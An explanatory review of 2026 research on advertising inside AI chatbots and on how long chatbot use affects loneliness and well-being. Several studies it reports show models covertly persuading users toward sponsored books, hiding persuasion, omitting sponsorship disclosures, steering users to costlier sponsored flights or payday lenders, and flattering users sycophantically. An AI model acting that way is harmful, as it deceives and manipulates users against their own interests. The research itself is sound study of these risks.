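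It isn't clear how much users mind ads in chatbots. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 64.6% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. At the time, most people hadn't seen one. In March 2026, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and few dismissals of ads, in an update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. It didn't say what the metrics were, and people may leave an ad alone because they haven't noticed it.

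### An experiment with e-books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a chatbot does the selling. They recruited 2,012 American e-book readers and let each choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to each reader to be sponsored, so a reader with no preference between sponsored and other books would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

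One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Readers in the other four groups each talked to one of five models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2). Each time the model searched the catalogue, it received the five best matches, one of them sponsored. The four chatbot groups differed in what the researchers told the model to do with the sponsored book and what they told the reader.

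| Group | How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | At the top of the results, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Shown first, with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | The model tried to talk readers into them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | As above, with "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
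| Concealed persuasion | The model hid that it was trying to persuade | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot did little by itself, since the 4.4-point difference between search and neutral chat placement could easily be chance. Adding persuasion by the model raised the share choosing a sponsored book by another 34 points, so it matters whether companies keep ads out of the answer, as OpenAI and Microsoft say they do. None of the five groups reproduces ChatGPT's current ads, which the chat model has no access to and does not recommend.

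The models sold the sponsored books partly by praising them and describing them at greater length. In the persuasion group, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims were rare. The tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were warnings or faint praise about the other books. The next best predictor was flat descriptions that gave readers no reason to want those books. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so a reader who was already leaning toward the sponsored book may have prompted some of them. Still, an auditor who checked only whether the praise was true would miss much of what the models did.

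Only 22.3% of readers in the persuasion group and 14.6% in the concealed group said afterwards that they had seen any bias. The detection score in the table is a stricter measure: the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored, with zero for readers who reported no bias. Readers who noticed persuasion were usually right about which books the model was promoting, so the main difficulty was noticing it.

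### Why the labels did so little

Disclosure is the usual remedy for hidden advertising. In this experiment, readers learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a label on each one, but more than half still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers took the label as a fact about the book and did not apply it to the chatbot's advice. The models also used nearly the same tactics as they did without disclosure, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

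This result doesn't rule out an effect from labels. The sponsored share was 5.7 percentage points lower with disclosure, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a range from a one-point rise to a 12-point fall. The researchers also recruited the two groups about three weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment. But even a 12-point fall would leave the sponsored share far above 20%.

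In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations, put the same ad in four places in the answer, and asked people to compare the versions. When the ad was labelled, preferences shifted toward the end of the answer. People also tended to prefer placements where the ad was harder to notice, which conflicts with both advertisers' interests and the goal of conspicuous disclosure.

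A stronger remedy is to stop the ad from affecting the advice. Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims. Xu and colleagues propose a design in which the chatbot first writes an answer without ads. Advertisers bid on broad categories, such as hotels, and a separate program inserts their finished, labelled ads between passages. The company can screen each ad in advance, and the advertiser never sees the user's question. The ads may still interrupt the answer, but nothing in this design pushes the chatbot to undersell options that aren't advertised.

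### Whether the readers were worse off

After choosing, readers could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the group, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Readers persuaded by a model were therefore about as attached to their books as readers who chose from a search page.

The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points after neutral chat placement. After search placement it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. If about 35% of readers had kept their book, a five-point fall means roughly one in seven of them changed their mind.

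Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models genuinely convinced readers. If so, the influence seems fairly harmless, at least to the reader. Someone with no strong preference may lose almost nothing by being pushed toward one of five suitable novels, and booksellers have long given such pushes. The second offer also resembles the test of reflective endorsement, since readers learned about the influence and could then reject the result.

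But the relevant comparison is between the book and the one the reader would otherwise have chosen, and the offer only compared the book with a dollar. Suppose a reader would have picked a novel worth $4 to her, and the model steers her to one worth $2. She would keep either book rather than take the dollar, so the test doesn't detect her $2 loss. The researchers never let readers choose again among the books, with fair descriptions of the ones the model had undersold.

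The stakes were also low. About two thirds of readers preferred a dollar to a book that sold for several times as much, so many can't have cared much which book they got. Nobody had to pay for the book, and because sponsorship was random, sponsored books matched readers as well as the others did on average. In a real shop, the products with the largest advertising budgets may be more expensive or worse. Salvi and colleagues note that real advertisers could instead match products to people better and persuade even more of them.

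The experiment provides strong evidence that chatbots can change what people choose, but only weak evidence about how much that harms them. Hidden influence can be manipulative even when the person influenced is content with the result, so the experiment doesn't rule out manipulation. The other books' authors and publishers also lose sales, whatever the reader thinks.

### When the sponsored option costs twice as much

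In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model act as a booking assistant with standing instructions to favour certain airlines. The model could recommend a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost about half as much, so the user would clearly lose if it chose the sponsored flight. The researchers worded the instruction as a suggestion so that a model could put the user first without disobeying an order.

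Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, although richer users had no more reason to want to waste $700.

To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the company's commission. They modelled the probability of recommending the sponsored flight as

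P = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁)

Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, c₁ and c₀ are the prices of the sponsored flight and the other flight, w is the user's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The number α is the model's baseline tendency to favour the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's income. Most models' recommendations varied with the user's wealth, and fewer varied consistently with the commission. The models behaved more as if they were following a general rule to favour the sponsor, with some allowance for users who couldn't afford it, than as if they were trying to earn more commission.

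In another test, the user asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, but on average the models didn't disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of the replies that brought up the alternative. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models least likely to recommend the more expensive flight in the main test, yet it didn't disclose the sponsorship in nearly every such reply.

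The results show how little protection users can expect from a model when a company instructs it to favour sponsors. They don't show that ordinary assistants secretly do this, because the instructions asked for it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the more resistant models here, but Salvi and colleagues, who gave firmer instructions, found no reliable difference in persuasion between those two and the other three. A model that resists a hint may therefore still follow an explicit instruction.

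### Asking for a comparison

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated Wu's tests on 12 models, including ten open models that Wu and colleagues hadn't tested. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's message asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table before choosing, the rate fell to 1.0%. For the other two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it fell from 53% to zero.

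The added sentence contained both a request for a table and an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. A version with only the instruction did almost as well on the ten open models, at 2.4%. Much of the effect may therefore come from users stating exactly what they want. That is useful advice for booking a flight, but someone choosing a novel has no criterion as clear as the lowest price.

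Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser worked less well, leaving the rate at 20.1%. The company's own instructions can also help, but a rule to serve only the customer only cut GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table cut it to zero. In Wu's tests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more when told to serve only the user, and nobody has explained why.

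The measured sponsored rate depends on which model judges the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies, the rate was 47%, 65% or 71%. The effect of asking for a table hardly changed between judges, so it is much more reliable than the starting rate.

Maier and colleagues also tested a harmful product, payday loans, which are short and expensive. When the user described serious money trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned a lender or such a loan in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The software counted any mention, including a warning, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figures by less than two percentage points. The researchers didn't test whether asking for a table would help in this case, but they argue that it wouldn't, because someone desperate for money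 can't shop around.

In Wu's version of the test, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders in at most 1% of trials, while every other model tested recommended them in at least 60%. A model can therefore receive a sponsor's instruction and still decline to recommend a dangerous offer. OpenAI's rules for real ads allow some financial advertisers under strict conditions and exclude sensitive topics. OpenAI doesn't include debt in its examples of those topics, but it doesn't present the list as complete.

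### Ad-supported and paid plans side by side

Companies defend ads as a way to fund access for people who can't or won't subscribe. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) work out when that is true, using a mathematical model of a single company that sets the quality, advertising and price of each plan. In the model, higher quality takes more computing power. Ads make the service less useful, but a better service makes its ads more valuable, for instance because it can identify more precisely what the user wants to buy.

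A company that sells only subscriptions has a reason to keep its cheap plans poor, because a good cheap plan tempts premium customers to switch. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be how much a customer values quality, F(θ) the share of customers who value it less, and f(θ) how densely customers cluster at that value. Leaving aside computing costs, the gain from improving the service for that customer depends on

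v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)

The subtracted part reflects the money the company loses on customers who value quality more, because they now have a better alternative. If customers are spread evenly, v(θ) = 2θ − 1, which is negative for the lower half, so a company that earns money only from subscriptions would offer those people nothing useful.

Ads improve the free service when better answers bring in enough extra advertising income to cover the computing costs and the lost premium sales. Some people who would otherwise have had no useful service then get one, and in the model they are the ones who clearly benefit.

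People on plans that combine a subscription with some ads are worse off than they would be without ads. They get lower quality, because ads reduce what they will pay for a good service and the extra advertising income doesn't make up for it. Customers who see no ads can also lose, by paying more. Suppose a customer values a premium plan at $30 a month and an $8 plan at $18. The cheaper plan leaves her $10 better off, so the company can charge at most $20 for premium. If ads reduce the $8 plan's value to $14, it leaves her only $6 better off, and the company can raise the premium price to $24 for the same service.

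ChatGPT's $8 Go plan, which carries ads, looks most like the model's middle plan. But the model has no competing companies, while ChatGPT's users could switch to Claude or Gemini. The model's starting point also doesn't match ChatGPT's history, because ChatGPT had a useful free plan without ads for years while investors covered the losses. The theory is more useful for identifying who might lose than for predicting how much they would lose.

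Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate limit on advertising can leave consumers better off than either no limit or a ban. A limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, which puts downward pressure on premium prices, while a ban removes the income that pays for the weakest plan. The finding concerns limits that apply to everyone, so it doesn't settle the case for bans that protect particular groups, such as US Senator Edward Markey's proposed ban for minors.

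### The missing sales records

Nobody outside the companies knows whether ads in working assistants change purchases as much as persuasion did in the e-book experiment. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability that a user ends up with a product when the company intervenes, minus the probability when it doesn't. By this measure, persuasion in the e-book experiment added 34 percentage points compared with neutral placement in the same chat. To measure the influence of ads in a working assistant, someone would have to withhold them from randomly chosen users and compare what both groups bought.

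Advertisers can add tracking codes to their links and follow visitors who arrive from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*. In October 2026, OpenAI announced more tools for measuring what ads achieve. But the ad didn't necessarily cause a sale that follows a click, since people who ask about tents are often about to buy one anyway.

Public evidence on whether ChatGPT ads work is mixed so far. MediaPost reported in *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn in August 2026 that they weren't seeing results from the ads. Days after those complaints, OpenAI announced that its ad income had reached a rate of $1 billion a year. Income is a poor measure of influence, though, because spending can grow quickly while advertisers are still experimenting.

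Researchers couldn't tell from sales figures alone whether users had benefited. They would also need to know what users paid, whether they returned the product, and what they would have bought after using an assistant that wasn't trying to sell them anything.

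## Trials and usage records on what long use does to adults

It is hard to tell whether months of talking to a chatbot have left a person better or worse off, because the people who talk to chatbots most differ from other people to begin with. If heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have started using it because they were lonely. It may even have helped them a little, though they are still lonelier than average.

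### Why comparing heavy and light users misleads

Write L₁ for how lonely a group would be on average after heavy chatbot use, and L₀ for how lonely the same group would be after light use. A survey that compares heavy users with light users measures

L₁(heavy) − L₀(light) = {L₁(heavy) − L₀(heavy)} + {L₀(heavy) − L₀(light)}

The chatbot's effect on its heavy users is L₁(heavy) − L₀(heavy). The rest of the gap between heavy and light users would have existed anyway. Suppose heavy users score 60 on a 100-point loneliness scale and light users score 50. If the heavy users would have scored 65 without the chatbot, it has lowered their loneliness by five points, even though the survey shows them ten points lonelier than light users.

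Random assignment removes the gap between groups that would have existed without the chatbot. If a coin toss decides who uses a chatbot, lonely people are equally likely to land in either group, so in a large trial the groups start out about equally lonely. But participants still choose how many extra minutes to chat and whether to finish the study, and both choices can reintroduce those differences.

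Surveying the same people repeatedly is the next best method, but the results are inconsistent. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, a rise in social chatbot use predicted a rise in loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict later connection. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with people. However, an event such as a divorce between the two surveys could produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had no effect.

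### The MIT and OpenAI trial of 2025

The first large trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, gave 981 people ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the accounts for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode and a kind of topic:

- The mode was text, an engaging voice, or a neutral voice with a more distant and professional manner.
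- The topic was personal (for example, reflecting on a treasured memory), non-personal (learning to budget) or left open.

The participants were in nine groups of about 109 people each. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (roughly, compulsive use).

Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the assigned modes or topics. People who used the chatbot more did worse on the outcomes, whichever group they were in, but this is a correlation because they chose how much to use it.

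An earlier summary, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reported that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, after adjusting for how long each person used the chatbot. But the voice itself may have changed how long people used it, in which case comparing people with equal usage partly undoes the random assignment. The unadjusted result is safer to rely on.

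Participants as a whole ended the month slightly less lonely, and they also socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so there is no way to tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

The trial also lost most of its participants, with only 981 of 2,539 finishing. If those who found the daily chats upsetting or pointless were the most likely to leave, the results describe the people who got on with ChatGPT. Most of those who stayed used it for little more than the required 140 minutes in total, so their results don't show how talking to a chatbot for three hours a night affects someone.

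One later finding from the same trial did vary with the assigned topic. Participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report that preference for a human fell by 10.3% among people assigned personal topics, while preference for AI rose by 11.6%. With open topics the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%, and with non-personal topics they were negligible. They argue that one good experience of AI support makes the next more likely, so people drift away from human support without deciding to.

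That may be right, but a more innocent explanation fits equally well. People who find a service better than they expected should think better of it. The participants stated a preference in a questionnaire, and the trial found no corresponding effect of topic on loneliness or dependence.

### How concentrated emotional use is

Phang and colleagues also examined ordinary use of ChatGPT, which nobody outside OpenAI could have done. They ran classifiers over more than three million conversations, without any person reading them. Each classifier was a language model instructed to look for one cue, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey".

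The researchers focused on people who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode. About 6,000 of them spoke mostly English. Even in this group, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers, often doing so in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number of people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most people's habits changed little. A few became more emotional with ChatGPT and others less so, but the records don't include what else was happening in their lives.

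Only a minority of the 4,076 users who chose to answer a survey considered ChatGPT a friend. Classifiers detected more emotional cues in the conversations of those who did. This is some reassurance about the accuracy of the classifiers, which the researchers had checked against only a small set of examples.

These figures shouldn't be applied to all ChatGPT use. The researchers picked voice users because they expected to find more emotion in voice conversations, and in a separate sample most cues were three to ten times as common there as in text.

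Emotional use makes up a small share of AI conversations, but a sizeable share of people report it. Shi, Fang and colleagues put emotional support at roughly 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used general-purpose assistants.

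Averages in this field can hide serious harm if it is concentrated in a few users. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users when Phang and colleagues wrote. If one in a thousand came to serious harm, that would be 400,000 people, but a trial of 981 people would include only about one such user.

### Adjusting how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

The trials by Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, come closest to an experiment on companion-like design. The researchers took an open model from Meta and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship: joking, claiming feelings and past experiences, disclosing things about itself, showing an interest in the user. They could then add or subtract that direction while the model was running. If h is the model's internal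 state and v is the direction, the altered state is

h + λv

At λ = +1 the model is as warm and forthcoming as the researchers made it, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Users can't easily override this setting by talking to the model, as they might a written instruction.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings of an AI model. They also randomised whether participants discussed emotional or political subjects and whether the model remembered earlier chats. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

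At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to four points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful.

By contrast, relationship-seeking models increased attachment. Averaged over the month, people who used one were sadder when conversations ended by six points out of 100, felt better understood by ten, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future by almost six. The researchers describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern known from addiction research. They classed 23% of all participants as wanting the model more while liking it less, and calculated that one extra person would show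 this pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one.

The label "dependency" seems too strong for that pattern. "Wanting" here means sadness at the end of a conversation, and it rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the model. People commonly feel a similar sadness when a month of evening classes ends.

The difference in emotional health between participants who used warm models and those who used cold ones was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another, and a change of 0.05 would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 by about two places. This null result is informative because the trial was big enough to find a small average effect of warmth and 89% of participants completed it.

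This result doesn't show that chatbots in general are harmless, because everyone in the comparison was using one. Kirk and colleagues ran a parallel study of 1,506 people who had one conversation and then none for a month. A month of emotional conversations left people no better off than one conversation did. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

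Attachment peaked at a warmth setting (λ) of about 0.5, and the warmest setting put people off. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale, and the trend was upward. A company that kept making its chatbot warmer for as long as users responded well would end up near the setting that produces the most attachment.

### Having a chatbot and doing without one

The best-known evidence that companions help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). Some of the same researchers ran the farewell experiments. They first looked at app reviews and found that only 4% of ChatGPT reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with up to 20% for one companion app, as De Freitas says in To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?* Apps whose reviews mentioned loneliness more often also had higher star ratings, but this is only a correlation among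 people who chose to write reviews.

The experiments provide stronger evidence. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, according to the version of the paper published in 2026. The researchers limit the claim to momentary loneliness over a day and a week, in a passage that the Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes.

Longer trials have been less encouraging:

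- At the University of British Columbia, researchers randomly assigned 296 first-term students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. Only texting a student reduced loneliness, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The fall was around 9%, as reported in The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).
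- In a 21-day trial with 183 people, described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a daily chat with a companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

In this trial, the word game was more addictive than the companion. That result deserves more attention than it gets, because people often assume that companions are unusually addictive. But the trial had only 183 participants, and an average can hide a few people who became addicted.

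A much larger French trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), found harm. It asked one group to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. Half of the 12,365 participants got the instruction, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Loneliness and depressive feelings rose, life satisfaction fell, and people ate more dinners alone, though they rated the conversations as enjoyable. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that the chats may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone less inclined to call a friend.

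This is direct evidence of cause, since the researchers randomly decided who got the instruction. But it applies to people told to confide in a chatbot every day, many of whom would not have chosen to. Participants also knew which group they were in. Describing troubles every day, whether to a chatbot or in a diary, may make people notice them more, and the control group had no such task. A trial with more than 12,000 people can also detect changes too small for any participant to notice.

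The French result and De Freitas's could both be true. A person can feel less lonely after each chat and still see friends less often over the course of a month.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. About 3% of their conversations were about relationships and personal reflection.

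Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day without it, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People also saw more of others in person and felt more supported, while their working time didn't change. Emotional state and general well-being didn't change significantly. Of the group, 42% said their social lives had improved, and about as many reported little or no change. Some had asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, instead of ChatGPT.

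These results call for caution because participants knew they were abstaining and may have made a point of seeing people. Before the final survey, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn $80 for abstaining and the one-day group less than $6. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for this difference in dropout and got similar results. The extension could detect ChatGPT use on any device, but the researchers relied on self-reports for other assistants used on a phone.

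In Zhao's trial, the heaviest daily users gained no more from stopping than anyone else, though people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more. If extra time with a chatbot made people lonely, the heaviest daily users should have gained most. The finding on daily use makes it less likely that the poor outcomes of heavy users in Fang's MIT and OpenAI trial were caused simply by the time they spent, although Zhao's figures for this are people's own estimates.

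### Flattering replies to personal problems

Experiments have also tested the effects of sycophancy, which training on approval can amplify. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, found that people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) summarise the result this way in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Someone who sees no fault of their own has little reason to apologise, so a reply that feels supportive could prolong a quarrel.

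Ibrahim and colleagues found something slightly different in one of their experiments, in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The choice of comparison can matter a great deal, because a chatbot that actively pushes back may improve people's behaviour while a flattering one leaves it unchanged.

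The main trial lasted three weeks and assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that the chatbot's agreement could do damage.

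People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 instead of 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They became almost as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They spent as much time with people as before and felt no less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard, so friends seemed less satisfying once people felt nearly as well understood by a program. A statistical analysis of the intermediate steps fits this explanation, but it can't establish that feeling understood by the chatbot caused the lower satisfaction, because the researchers controlled only which chatbot people used.

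The effects are small and were not concentrated among people with weak social ties. The neutral version was unusually bare, because a second pass by the model removed any remaining validating language. Real assistants probably fall between the two versions, so choosing a less flattering one would make a difference of less than 0.19 points.

### Why ratings and return visits are weak evidence of help

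People can return to a chatbot because they are attached to it or because it helps them, so a return visit is weak evidence of help. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people a chatbot has helped return the next week, and so do 50% of people who have grown attached to it without benefit. If a user was equally likely to be in either group, learning that they returned raises the probability that the chatbot helped them from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. The same reasoning applies to any signal that attachment produces almost as often as benefit does.

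The trials suggest that attachment produces such signals. In Kirk's trial, the warm models made people want more AI companionship without improving their health. The French participants enjoyed the conversations that left them lonelier on average. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

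Ratings are even less reliable because companies usually collect them after a single reply or conversation, which is when Kirk's participants overrated warmth most. Ratings collected after a month would be more reliable, although an attached user might still give a high one.

A popular chatbot isn't necessarily bad, but a company needs to measure something besides popularity, such as whether users randomly given the new version sleep better or see more of their friends.

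### Sizes of effect, follow-up and drop-out

| Trial | What the researchers compared | Length | Main result | Drop-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and three kinds of topic | 28 days | No significant effect of mode or topic | 61% |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm and cold models | 4 weeks | Sadness at parting up 6 points in 100; emotional health unchanged (0.00 SD) | 11% |
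| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic and neutral chatbots | 3 weeks | Social satisfaction down 0.20 SD; time with people unchanged | 16% with a chatbot, 10% without |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days and one day without AI | 2 weeks, then a survey 2 weeks later | Loneliness down 0.10 SD, and 0.16 SD in the later survey | 14% and 26% |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal chats and usual habits | 28 days | Loneliness up, life satisfaction down | 20% allowed for in the plan |

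SD stands for standard deviation. The figure for planned drop-out comes from the French team's advance plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026).

The evidence at the end of 2025 suggested that a month of chatbot use had no measurable effect on the average adult's well-being, and that the heaviest users were worse off for reasons nobody could separate. The two 2026 trials that compared more AI use with less, in France and the United States, both found more loneliness with more use. The evidence now leans toward a small average harm to people's social lives. This isn't settled, because one trial required participants to confide in a chatbot and the other had uneven drop-out between groups.

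Neither trial links the harm to dark patterns. The French participants used whatever tool they liked, and Zhao's participants used ChatGPT mostly for work and information. Even an honest assistant that answers every question gives its user less reason to ask a colleague. The trials that did vary the chatbot's design, by Kirk and Ibrahim, found changes in attachment and satisfaction but not in mental health or time spent with people.

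The longest of these trials followed people for about a month, and some of the questionnaires may measure the wrong thing. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 called themselves dependent on chatbots. Those 74 did not score as dependent on existing scales, including those from which Fang's team drew its two. They talked more about constant use and handing over tasks than about emotional need. A trial could therefore report no effect on dependence even if its participants were becoming dependent in a sense they would recognise.

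### Remedies that researchers have tested

Making replies less human is the remedy with the best evidence. In Kirk's trial, people became less attached to the colder models but found them just as helpful, and the models became more likeable over the month. They didn't measurably improve anyone's health. At the coldest setting, 15.8% of those who chose to say goodbye at the end felt worse afterwards, about five times the rate at the other settings, so a model can be too cold. Fang's neutral voice, a milder version of the same remedy, made no significant difference.

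There is less evidence for limiting what a chatbot remembers. Shi, Fang and colleagues want regulators to cap memory across sessions in emotionally supportive conversations, because they expect familiarity to speed up attachment. Kirk and colleagues tested memory and mostly found no effect on how people felt about the model or on their health, although people whose chatbot had memory saw it as slightly more of a friend. People still found warm models personalised when the models had no memory of earlier chats. The chats in that trial were short, and a year of remembered personal conversations might have a different effect.

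Companies can easily let users choose a chatbot's style, and they already do. Ibrahim's 500 participants had that choice, and most picked flattery. The experiment didn't warn them about the consequences, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing such a warning next.

A break from AI reduced loneliness in Zhao's trial, and the difference remained two weeks after participants could use AI again. Those who had taken the break also said they were using AI less than the control group. But ChatGPT records, which about half of the original participants shared, showed no significant difference between the groups in messages or time spent.

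## What is known about engagement effects in minors

The trials described so far studied adults. For minors, researchers have good figures on how many use chatbots and what for, and a growing number of surveys on loneliness and dependence, but very little evidence that separates cause from effect.

### How many minors use chatbots, and for how long

Headlines about children and chatbots often mix up having ever used a chatbot, using one every day, and using one for company, even though the share of children who do each can differ tenfold.

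*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is a Pew Research Center survey of US teenagers. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, covers children as young as nine. *Talking to machines* is a survey by the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online-safety regulator. For *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), the British regulator Ofcom used software to record, with families' permission, which sites and apps children opened over 28 days. Unlike survey answers, these results don't depend on what children remember or are willing to report.

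| Source | Who and when | Any use | Daily use | Use for company or support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | 64% | About 30% | 16% for casual conversation; 12% for emotional support or advice |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | 67% chatbots; 86% any AI | 24% any AI | 37% of AI users have discussed feelings or problems; 5% do so daily |
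| eSafety Commissioner | 1,950 Australian children aged 10–17, early 2026 | 78% assistants | 20% of users | 8% have used a companion |
| Ofcom | 701 UK children aged 8–14, October 2025 to March 2026 | 55% visited an AI service in a month | – | About 2% each visited Character.AI and PolyBuzz in a month |

Even the daily figures measure different things. Common Sense Media's includes the AI summaries above Google search results, which a child can read without choosing to use AI. The Australian figure is a share of users, not of all children.

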